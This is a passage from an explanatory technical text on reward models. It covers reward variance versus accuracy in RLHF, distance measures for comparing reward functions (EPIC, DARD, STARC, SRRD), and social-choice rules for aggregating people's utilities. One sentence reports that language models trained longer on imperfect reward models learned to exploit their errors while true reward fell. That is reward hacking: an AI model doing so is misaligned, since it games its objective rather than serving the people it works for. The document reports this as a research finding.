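Rafailov and colleagues point out that in the actor-critic methods developers commonly use, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the term that depends only on the prompt does not affect the optimum, but leaving it in can make the gradient so variable that learning becomes unstable. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that a prompt-dependent shift changes PPO's updates but not those of DPO or of its own method, which uses only differences between scores. Subtracting the group's mean also removes the effect of the shift.

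The gaps between scores affect the path even more. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask why more accurate reward models don't always produce better language models. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The speed of training depends on the reward variance, which measures how widely scores differ across the responses the language model is likely to give.

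Suppose a model gives two responses 49.95 per cent of the time each and a third 0.1 per cent of the time. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, and another scores them 1, −0.98 and −1. Both rank the responses in the same order, so they are equally accurate, and both have the same range, so neither is a scaled-down version of the other. The variance of the reward across the model's responses is 0.004 under the first and 0.98 under the second. The first clearly separates only the third response from the others, and the model hardly ever gives that response.

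Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others arbitrarily slowly. Even a perfectly accurate one can be slower than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. (That result is for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every response.)

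To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model in place of the true preferences. They fitted five reward models to its outputs. The share of prompts with responses from Pythia itself ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the five, and the remaining prompts used responses from a public dataset. The sixth reward model was the true reward with the gaps between its values shrunk, which kept their order but lowered the variance. They normalised all six to the same scale. The table shows how well each property predicted the gains after one pass through the training prompts.

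| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in its own score | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The squeezed reward ordered every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, training on some of the fitted models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, their advantage disappeared, and the true reward could start to fall as the language model learned to exploit their errors.

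The correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlations for accuracy partly reflect the design. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy can look better with other sets of reward models. The result for the squeezed reward doesn't depend on these correlations, though. Squeezing is a strictly increasing change, so best-of-n would choose the same responses with either version. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, the optimum would also be the same, and only the training path would differ. With the penalty, squeezing also moves the optimum closer to the reference model, because smaller gaps in reward justify less departure from it.

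Reward variance also depends on the language model that writes the responses. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models. Training with the highest-variance reward model always raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

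## How can two reward functions be compared?

To compare two reward functions, we put each into a standard form that removes shaping and scale, then measure how far apart the standard forms are. Subtracting one function from the other is not enough, because equivalent reward functions can assign very different rewards.

The Euclidean distance between two reward functions, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all steps, doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 puts the new function very far from the old one but doesn't change the ranking of policies. If we instead shrink every reward to a millionth of its size, the resulting function and its negative are almost identical at every step, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples.

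Researchers usually compare a learned reward function with the true one by training an agent on the learned reward and scoring its behavior with the true reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this takes a lot of computation and that a low score can result from a failure of training rather than a flaw in the learned reward. They also object that a reward function can score well by getting only the best outcome right, and then fail once that outcome becomes unreachable.

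### One representative for each class

Alternatively, we can replace each reward function with a fixed representative of its equivalence class, called its canonical form. We then divide each canonical form by some measure of its size, which removes the unit, and compute the distance between the results.

Every class contains functions scaled down almost to zero, so any two classes have members that are arbitrarily close together. The shortest distance between their members is therefore not a useful measure of how much two classes differ.

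Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance of this kind, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random and independently. To see why shaping disappears, write m for the average potential of a random state. Shaping with Φ changes the four terms by

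- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

and these add up to zero.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of steps and computes the distance as √(1 − ρ)/√2. The correlation does not depend on the unit in which each reward is measured. The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when the canonical forms are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

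Gleave and colleagues deliberately left transition probabilities out of the formula. They give two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff. The functions have the same best policy if the agent always lands where it intends, but different ones if the floor is slippery. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, whereas an agent trained on a floor that isn't slippery would reveal no difference.

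A small EPIC distance provably limits how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16K‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K, which is at least 1, measures how badly the sample neglects steps that the optimal agents take. This is a loose guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 and −1, no policy can lose more than 20, so even with K = 1 the bound tells us nothing unless the distance is below 1/8.

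### Steps that cannot happen

Because EPIC pairs states at random, it asks for the reward of steps such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has never seen such a step and may return any number at all. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore propose DARD, which draws the states from a model of the environment:

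C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. These two states are close together, though the last term can still contain an impossible step because S″ may not be reachable from S′. The distance is now valid only for environments that behave like the model.

EPIC and DARD both remove shaping but not successor redistribution, so they can give a small distance between reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose a slot machine has a left and a right lever, and the agent wins or loses with equal probability whichever it pulls. One reward function gives 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and an extra 1 for pulling the left lever. The other is the same except that the extra 1 is for the right lever. The agent controls only the choice of lever, so the two functions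 rank all policies in opposite orders. But most of the variation in reward comes from winning or losing, which both functions score identically. Their correlation is therefore 0.995, and both EPIC and DARD give a distance of only 0.05.

### STARC distances

Skalse and colleagues require a canonical form to remove redistribution as well as shaping, which together with scaling are the only changes that preserve the policy ordering. They call the resulting family STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Any linear canonical form that meets the requirement will do, with any norm (a rule for the size of a list of numbers) to remove the unit. Their most practical choice fixes some policy π, the same for both reward functions, and uses

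C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return of π from state s. This is the advantage of each action over π. As we saw earlier, advantages lie on a ratio scale, so dividing by their overall size leaves nothing arbitrary.

Suppose a robot is either in a hall or at its dock. At each step it can stay or move to the other place, and γ is 0.5. The "dock" reward gives 1 for each step the robot stays at the dock. The "disguised" reward is the dock reward doubled and then shaped with a potential of 10 in the hall. The "rest" reward gives 1 for each step the robot stays in either place.

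| Reward | Stay in hall | Leave hall | Stay at dock | Leave dock | Advantage of leaving hall | Advantage of leaving dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Disguised | −5 | −10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Let π be the policy "always stay". Staying somewhere for ever is worth twice the reward for one step, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Under the dock reward, the hall is worth 0 and the dock is worth 2. The advantage of leaving the hall is 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1, and the advantage of leaving the dock is 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2. The advantage of staying is always 0, so the two advantages of leaving describe each reward function completely.

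Dividing (1, −2) by its length, √5, gives (0.45, −0.89). The disguised reward gives exactly the same pair, so its distance from the dock reward is 0, although the original tables are 12.3 apart. The rest reward becomes (−0.71, −0.71). Its distance from the dock reward is

√[(0.45 + 0.71)² + (−0.89 + 0.71)²] ≈ 1.17

on a scale that runs from 0 to 2, although those two tables are only 1 apart.

### What the distance guarantees

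Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by the regret it allows, meaning the return lost by following the wrong reward function. A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

J₁ is the expected return under R₁, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies. A small sound distance means that a change which looks good by R₂ can't do much damage by R₁. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies loses at least L times the same quantity. A large distance then means that the two functions really do disagree about something. (The full definition adds a condition for rewards that treat all policies alike.)

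The robot example shows why STARC distances have both properties. We can plot each policy as a point whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are the discounted numbers of times the robot leaves the hall and the dock, respectively. If the robot is equally likely to start in either place, "always stay" is at (0, 0), "go to the dock and stay" at (0.5, 0), "go to the hall and stay" at (0, 0.5), and "always move" at (1, 1). Policies that choose at random fill the four-sided region between these points. A policy's expected return is the return of always staying, plus each count multiplied by the advantage of leaving that place. The two advantages therefore form an arrow in the direction in which return increases fastest, and a STARC distance measures how much the directions of two such arrows differ.

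If two reward functions point in nearly the same direction, a change of policy that doesn't lower expected reward under one can lower it only slightly under the other, so the comparison is sound. If their directions differ, some changes of policy leave expected reward the same under one but alter it under the other. The region of possible policies has some width in every direction, so it contains two policies a reasonable distance apart that differ by such a change, which makes the comparison complete.

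Under the rest reward, "go to the dock and stay" and "go to the hall and stay" both have a return of 1.5, so they lie on the same level line. Under the dock reward, their returns are 1.5 and 0, the best and worst possible.

All distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, but the factors aren't always negligible. For example, the distance between the dock and rest rewards falls from 1.17 to 0.94 if π chooses at random instead of always staying.

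EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its regret bound is still valid, but it grows with the size of the rewards, which can be very large when they depend mostly on chance. DARD has no published regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues construct two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps but have a positive DARD distance. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could be complete for every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect, so no policy can do worse than another. STARC distances avoid this limitation only because each is defined for a fixed environment.

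### How well do the distances predict losses?

Distances between reward functions correlate fairly well with regret in small random environments. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared each distance with the regret from optimising the wrong member of the pair. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Other choices did far worse, such as EPIC's canonical form combined with norms that depend only on the largest entry, which had a correlation of 0.052.

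In larger environments, the distances must be estimated from samples, and their absolute values become hard to trust. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it as 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that the true reward and its shaped copy disagreed substantially.

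Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in a maze. Two methods produced rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on them did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two other methods produced rewards with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on those did badly. The same held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

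Wulfe and colleagues found a case where EPIC ranks reward functions in the wrong order. They trained agents to control a robot arm using each of two reward functions, one fitted to reward labels and the other to comparisons.

| Reward function | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

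DARD ranks the reward functions correctly, but a gap of 0.014 gives little indication of the collapse in the last row. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD where neighbouring steps all have similar rewards, as in robotics with very short time steps, because noise in the reward model can then obscure the real differences.

Researchers still use EPIC distance. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reward models that score images reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code and revises it based on how an agent trained on it behaves. The paper cites EPIC distances as further evidence that later revisions mostly adjust the weights on existing terms and seldom change a reward's structure.

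### When most steps are missing

A canonical form averages over many steps, but real data may contain few of them. A grid of 100 squares has 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect on EPIC. They took a reward of 1 for every step, shaped it at random, and computed the canonical value of one step, which should be 0. The result was always 0 with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

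Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD, adds four more averages to the canonical form. These cancel the leftover potentials using mostly states that the agent reached. They prove that if M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the relative error from missing steps is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC.

SRRD has a smaller error bound than DARD only because the paper's definition divides the error by the number of terms in the canonical form, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. Without this division, both have the same bound, 8M/3.

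The experiments are better evidence. On grids of 400 squares, SRRD recognised shaped copies of a reward from much less data than the other methods needed. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did hardly better than using no canonical form. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to guess which agent a reward function came from, in 28 combinations of task and type of reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24, often by only a few percentage points. That experiment tests whether the distances distinguish agents, not whether they predict regret.

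Nyanhongo and colleagues leave STARC out of these tests because it needs the value of a policy, which they think takes too much computation in large environments. Skalse and colleagues say the same calculation takes little computation, since the policy is fixed and there is no need to search for a good one.

### What the distances leave out

All these distances require the two functions to be defined on the same states and actions. If one reward describes a robot by its joint angles and the other by camera images, someone must first supply a mapping between them, and an error in that mapping will look like a difference in values.

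The measured distance also depends on the environment or the data. Two rewards at a STARC distance of 0 on a slippery floor may be far apart on a dry one. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment where the agent will work, which assumes that we know that environment. EPIC distance depends on the sample of data. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that was identical to the true one except for a "mirage", a spot far from the goal that gives more reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 on data from random movement and 0.00005 on data from an expert, because both rarely went near the mirage. Agents trained on this reward failed completely. Data from a mixture of the two behaviours covered the maze better and raised the distance to 0.40.

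Worst-case regret may be too strict a standard. A robot trained on the rest reward could in principle move from the best policy under the dock reward to the worst, losing the full 1.5. But if it fully optimised the rest reward, it would stay where it was, which gives a return of 1 under the dock reward and a loss of 0.5. Which loss matters depends on where training starts and how far it gets. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest looking for weaker ones.

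These metrics need a reference reward to compare against. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends them mainly for datasets that contain the true rewards. Where no true rewards exist, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models learned by different methods and trusting the larger clusters, although models from methods that share a flaw would cluster too. Even an official reward can be a poor reference. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural.

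### Comparing two language reward models

If we again treat a prompt as a starting state and a response as a single action, the canonical form is the score minus the average score of some fixed set of responses to the same prompt. Comparing scores without this step can be very misleading. Suppose one model scores two coding answers 3 and 1 and two medical answers 8 and 7, while another swaps the scores within each pair, giving 1 and 3, and 7 and 8. The raw scores have a correlation of 0.85 because both models score the medical answers higher than the coding answers. After we subtract each prompt's average, the correlation is −1 because the models rank the answers to each prompt in opposite order.

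If developers will adjust the penalty β to suit each reward model, the overall scale of its rewards is arbitrary and should be removed by dividing by one factor shared across all prompts. Dividing by a separate factor for each prompt would discard the trade-offs between prompts. For best-of-n selection, only the order of responses within each prompt matters. Both reward models must also score the same responses, drawn from a source that resembles the language model they will be used to train.

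In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' score ranges differed greatly, so the researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs two lists put in the same order. Using one prompt avoids the problem of separate zeros for different prompts. Using ranks removes the unit, but also all information about the sizes of the gaps between scores. The researchers still found large differences between models trained for similar purposes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also compares ranks, but only for words in both model families' vocabularies.

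*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) keeps the size of the gap between the rewards for two responses. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels any constant added to all rewards for that prompt, and the difference is then divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that dataset. If that standard deviation is computed across many prompts, however, it still depends on these arbitrary constants, so a model whose constants vary widely between prompts will appear to have small gaps.

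A distance can also be tailored to a training method. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers training with a penalty for moving away from a base model. It bounds the difference in true reward after training on two reward models by a multiple of the Euclidean distance between their scores, averaged over the base model's responses. This distance rightly depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling a reward changes the trained model when the penalty weight β is fixed. But adding a constant that depends only on the prompt can increase the distance without changing the outcome of training, so the bound is tighter if we first shift the scores to be as close as possible for each prompt.

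When reward models are used to select data across prompts, a distance between them should keep each prompt's zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. The larger model trained without this information ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts than its counterpart trained with it (76.1 per cent against 75.3). But when each model picked the top 30 per cent of responses from the whole pool, the responses picked by the model trained without the information had an average human rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A distance that removed the zero points would miss the difference that made its counterpart better at this selection.

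## Can the objectives of different people be added?

We can add the utilities of different people only if one unit of utility means the same for each of them, and we can't tell from their preferences whether it does. Suppose a council will build either a park or a library, and only two residents, Ann and Bilal, will use it.

| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Bilal | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
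| Bilal's utilities times 10 | 10 | 20 |
| New total | 13 | 21 |

Utility is measured on an interval scale, so multiplying Bilal's utilities by 10 doesn't change the preferences they represent. But it changes which option has the higher total, from the park to the library. Ann's and Bilal's utilities therefore need a common unit before they can be added, but they don't need a common zero, because adding a constant to Bilal's utilities would raise both totals equally.

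### Which comparisons does each rule need?

A rule for combining utilities takes one utility function per person and ranks the options for the group. In 1970 Amartya Sen described each assumption about how far different people's utilities can be compared by the changes we can make to everyone's utilities together without changing the information in them. A rule respects the assumption if none of those changes alters its ranking. The table draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and on *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applies these ideas to automated systems that share out scarce resources. A subscript i marks a number that can differ between people, and every a is positive.

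| Assumption | Admissible transformations | What we can compare between people | Rules permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | a separate increasing function for each person | nothing | only dictatorship |
| Interval, no comparison | aᵢu + bᵢ | nothing | only dictatorship |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | one increasing function for everyone | who is better off | ranking by the worst-off person, or by another position such as the median |
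| Interval, comparable units | au + bᵢ | gains and losses | adding utilities |
| Interval, full comparability | au + b | levels, gains and losses | the rules in the two rows above, and mixtures of them |
| Ratio, full comparability | au | all of these, and ratios | also adding square roots or other powers |

(From the third row on, the last column also assumes that the rule treats everyone alike.)

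The first row is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It gives a complete and transitive ranking, whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people evaluate x and y. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
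- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

With three or more options and only ordinal preferences, no rule for combining people's preferences meets all of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail to give a transitive ranking. If one person ranks three options in the order x, y, z, another y, z, x, and a third z, x, y, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

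*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) recounts Sen's result that replacing ordinal utilities with interval scales doesn't help. Independence lets us use only two of each person's numbers at a time, and a positive affine transformation can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, 40u − 30 turns 1 and 2 into 10 and 50. The extra information in an interval scale lies in the ratios of differences, which require at least three options.

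Comparisons between people help us combine their objectives. If we can tell who is better off, we can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is, as in John Rawls's theory of justice. If we can compare one person's gain with another's, we can add utilities. Even with only a common zero, we can rank options by how many people fall below it, as some measures of poverty do.

Adding the square roots of people's utilities gives extra weight to those who are badly off, but it requires a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 0 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The square roots add up to 3 and 4, so the equal option is better. If we add 16 to every utility, the square roots add up to 9 and about 8.94, so the unequal option is better.

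Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define an autonomous agent as aligned if it always maximises the expected future welfare of society. On that definition, we can't say whether an agent is aligned until we have chosen a row of the table. (Their own table permits only the worst-off or the best-off person as the standard when levels are comparable, but the median person passes the same tests.)

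Which row is right depends partly on what the utilities measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons between people are hardest to justify for private feelings and easier for objective goods such as resources. If utility measures how far people's desires are satisfied, we could treat everyone's best options as equally satisfying, and likewise their worst options. But then a person with expensive tastes can claim more than others, and one who has learned to want little can claim less.

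### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems to justify adding utilities without any comparison between people. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- So do the preferences of a social observer, who ranks lotteries on behalf of the group.
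- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

Then the observer's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where every weight is positive. To see why, note that two lotteries which give everyone the same expected utilities must be equally good for the observer. W therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages those expected utilities, and it averages W in the same proportions. A function that respects averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

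The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An observer who gives Ann and Bilal equal weights prefers the park, while one who gives Bilal three times Ann's weight prefers the library, and both satisfy all three assumptions. If we multiply Bilal's utilities by 10, we can divide his weight by 10 and keep the same ranking. The theorem avoids Sen's impossibility result because the weights can change when the utility functions do, so the weights already include the comparison between people.

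Harsanyi later proposed choosing each person's utility function so that all the weights come out equal. Somebody can always do this, whatever the original weights were, and Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies it. They think Harsanyi was closer to the truth in 1955, when he accepted that each observer has a personal set of weights. (Sen and Weymark's objection that these utilities might not measure well-being is a separate matter.)

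The theorem also needs everyone to agree about probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bilal consider a joint venture. If demand is high, Ann gains 2 and Bilal loses 3, and if demand is low, Ann loses 3 and Bilal gains 2. Ann thinks high demand is 90 per cent likely, while Bilal thinks low demand is 90 per cent likely. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so both favour the venture and the observer has to agree. But if the observer weights them equally, the total is −1 whatever happens. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people with different utility functions follow Savage's theory and agree about at least one choice, an observer can respect both of them only if their probabilities are the same.

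### Three ways to make people's utilities comparable

We could rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. We could divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. Or we could choose a baseline, such as what happens if nobody agrees, and multiply people's gains over it instead of adding them. The result is called the Nash product, after John Nash's theory of bargaining.

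The three methods can each recommend something different. Suppose Ann and Bilal share a flat and some money to spend on it, and the baseline is to keep the money.

| Option | Ann | Bilal | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano | 10 | 1 | **1.1** | 2.71 | 10 |
| Sofa | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.59 | **24** |
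| New bicycle | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | **2.84** | 0 |
| Used bicycle | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 0 |

If Ann's and Bilal's utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, the piano has the highest total. Scaling them to have equal variances puts the new bicycle first, because most of Ann's utilities are at or near the ends of the scale while Bilal's are more spread out. Ann's standard deviation is 4.1 and Bilal's is 3.5, so dividing each person's utilities by their own standard deviation shrinks Ann's more. The sofa, the only option that both of them like a fair amount, has the highest product.

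With equal variances, the result depends on options nobody would choose. The used bicycle is worse than the new one for Bilal and no better for Ann. But if the shop stops selling it, the standard deviations become 4.2 and 3.9, and the piano wins by 2.61 to 2.57. Equal ranges have the same weakness when an added option becomes someone's best or worst. Suppose the shop also sells a drum kit that Ann would rate at −10 and Bilal at 0. Ann's range doubles, so the piano still gets 1 from her but the new bicycle gets 0.5 instead of 0. The new bicycle now wins by 1.5 to 1.1, because Ann's dislike of a drum kit nobody proposed to buy has reduced her influence. Hall and colleagues warn that people can exploit this dependence by changing how they rate an irrelevant option.

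Giving everyone the same range also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The scaled utilities would be 0 and 1 whether someone was choosing between two paint colours or two medical treatments. Equalising variances relies on a similar assumption, which Whitfill and Slocum made when they divided each annotator's payments by their standard deviation.

The Nash product doesn't require a common unit. Multiplying Bilal's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing one person's unit only adds a constant to it. The zero points don't matter either, because each gain is a difference from the baseline.

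The baseline does matter, however. If failing to agree would leave Bilal at −4 instead of 0, the sofa would score 6 × 8 = 48 and the piano 10 × 5 = 50. Making Bilal's fallback worse moves the choice towards what Ann wants. This may be realistic in bargaining, but it is hard to see why it should be fair. Hall and colleagues describe the product as the result of relaxing Arrow's independence condition so that the ranking can also depend on one fixed benchmark.

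Hall and colleagues apply these rules to a power grid that can't accept all the electricity from its customers' solar panels. If a lost unit of power costs every owner the same, the operator can minimise the total loss. If the operator knows only who is worse off, it can minimise the largest loss. If each owner's cost per unit is unknown, it can maximise the product of the amounts it accepts from the owners, with total shutdown as the baseline. An engineer who picks one of these rules is therefore making an assumption about comparability, which Hall and colleagues recommend stating in the design.

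### A unit as a change to the world

Another way to find a common unit is to look for something outside people's heads that affects them all equally. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define a unit as a family of changes to the world. For each number t there is a change φ_t that turns a situation x into another situation. Making a change of size t and then one of size t′ is the same as making one of size t + t′. The family is a unit for a utility function u if

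u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every situation x and every feasible t. A group's utilities are comparable if one family is a unit for all of them. For example, if an extra litre of olive oil always raises everyone's utility by 1, whatever else they have, then "add t litres of olive oil" is a common unit.

Caradonna and Raines prove that every sufficiently smooth utility function has such a unit, and that the unit determines the function up to an added constant. So once we choose a unit, each person's utility is on a difference scale. They also prove that if a group's utilities are comparable, the only transformations guaranteed to keep them comparable are au + bᵢ, with the same a for everyone. These are the admissible transformations in the "comparable units" row. A rule that is unaffected by them, treats people alike and meets Arrow's remaining conditions must add the utilities.

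Harsanyi's weighted sum, the sum of range-scaled utilities and the Nash product are all sums of comparable utilities that differ only in the unit. For example, suppose a club will hold a draw that pays every member the same prize of £0, £50 or £100. Ann's utilities for the prizes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and Bilal's are 0, 0.8 and 1. The last column shows the probability of £100 at which a gamble between £100 and £0 is as good for the club as a certain £50.

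| A small step of the unit | Utilities that rise equally | Resulting rule | Chance of £100 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one percentage point of probability from £0 to £100 | the original ones | range-scaled sum | 65% |
| Move one percentage point from £0 to £50 | Ann's times 2, Bilal's times 1.25 | Harsanyi's sum, with these weights | 61.5% |
| Raise the chances of £50 and £100 by 1 per cent of their current values | logarithms of expected utility | Nash product | 63.2% |

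In the second row, for instance, the step raises Ann's original utility by 0.005 and Bilal's by 0.008, so we multiply Ann's utility by 2 and Bilal's by 1.25 to make both rise by 0.01. In the third row, the step raises each person's expected utility by 1 per cent, which raises both logarithms by the same amount. Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, every common unit is one of these kinds or a combination of them.

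They claim that a planner who adds the utilities is consistent, because one description of the unit fits everyone. They don't claim that the utilities measure how happy anybody feels, or that there is a single right unit. When several exist, they say, choosing between them takes further economic or moral considerations. Harsanyi's problem of choosing weights has therefore become a problem of choosing a unit. This seems like progress, because people can discuss whether moving a percentage point of probability from £0 to £50 benefits Ann and Bilal equally, but have no basis for discussing a bare weight of 1.25.

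Some groups have no common unit. If Ann and Bilal care only about the park and the library, any change that helps one of them hurts the other. To have a common unit, they would need something else that they both want, such as lower taxes.

Even money doesn't automatically work. Caradonna and Raines consider three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Economists often measure a household's welfare by how much money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to live as well as it does. On this measure the reforms cost the households 1.55 and 1.31 in total, so the second is better. But these measures have no common unit, although all three use the same prices. Their logarithms do have one, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, and on that scale the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so the first reform is better. (That unit also embodies a judgment, since it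 counts a 1 per cent gain for a rich household the same as a 1 per cent gain for a poor one.)

### What does a reward model add up?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single reward model to them. This combines the annotators' preferences by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell identified this rule as the Borda count, a voting method that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

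This follows from how the Bradley-Terry model fits data when annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. If response a has a higher score than response b, the model predicts that a does better than b against every other response, so a has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins.

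The Borda count can rank two replies in the opposite order from the sum of utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population with two groups. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators slightly prefer a joking reply to a plain one, with a utility gap of 1, and the other 30 per cent hate the joke, with a gap of −10. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the plain reply has the higher total utility. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses the joke 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. The joke therefore wins 0.7 × 73 = 51 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score.

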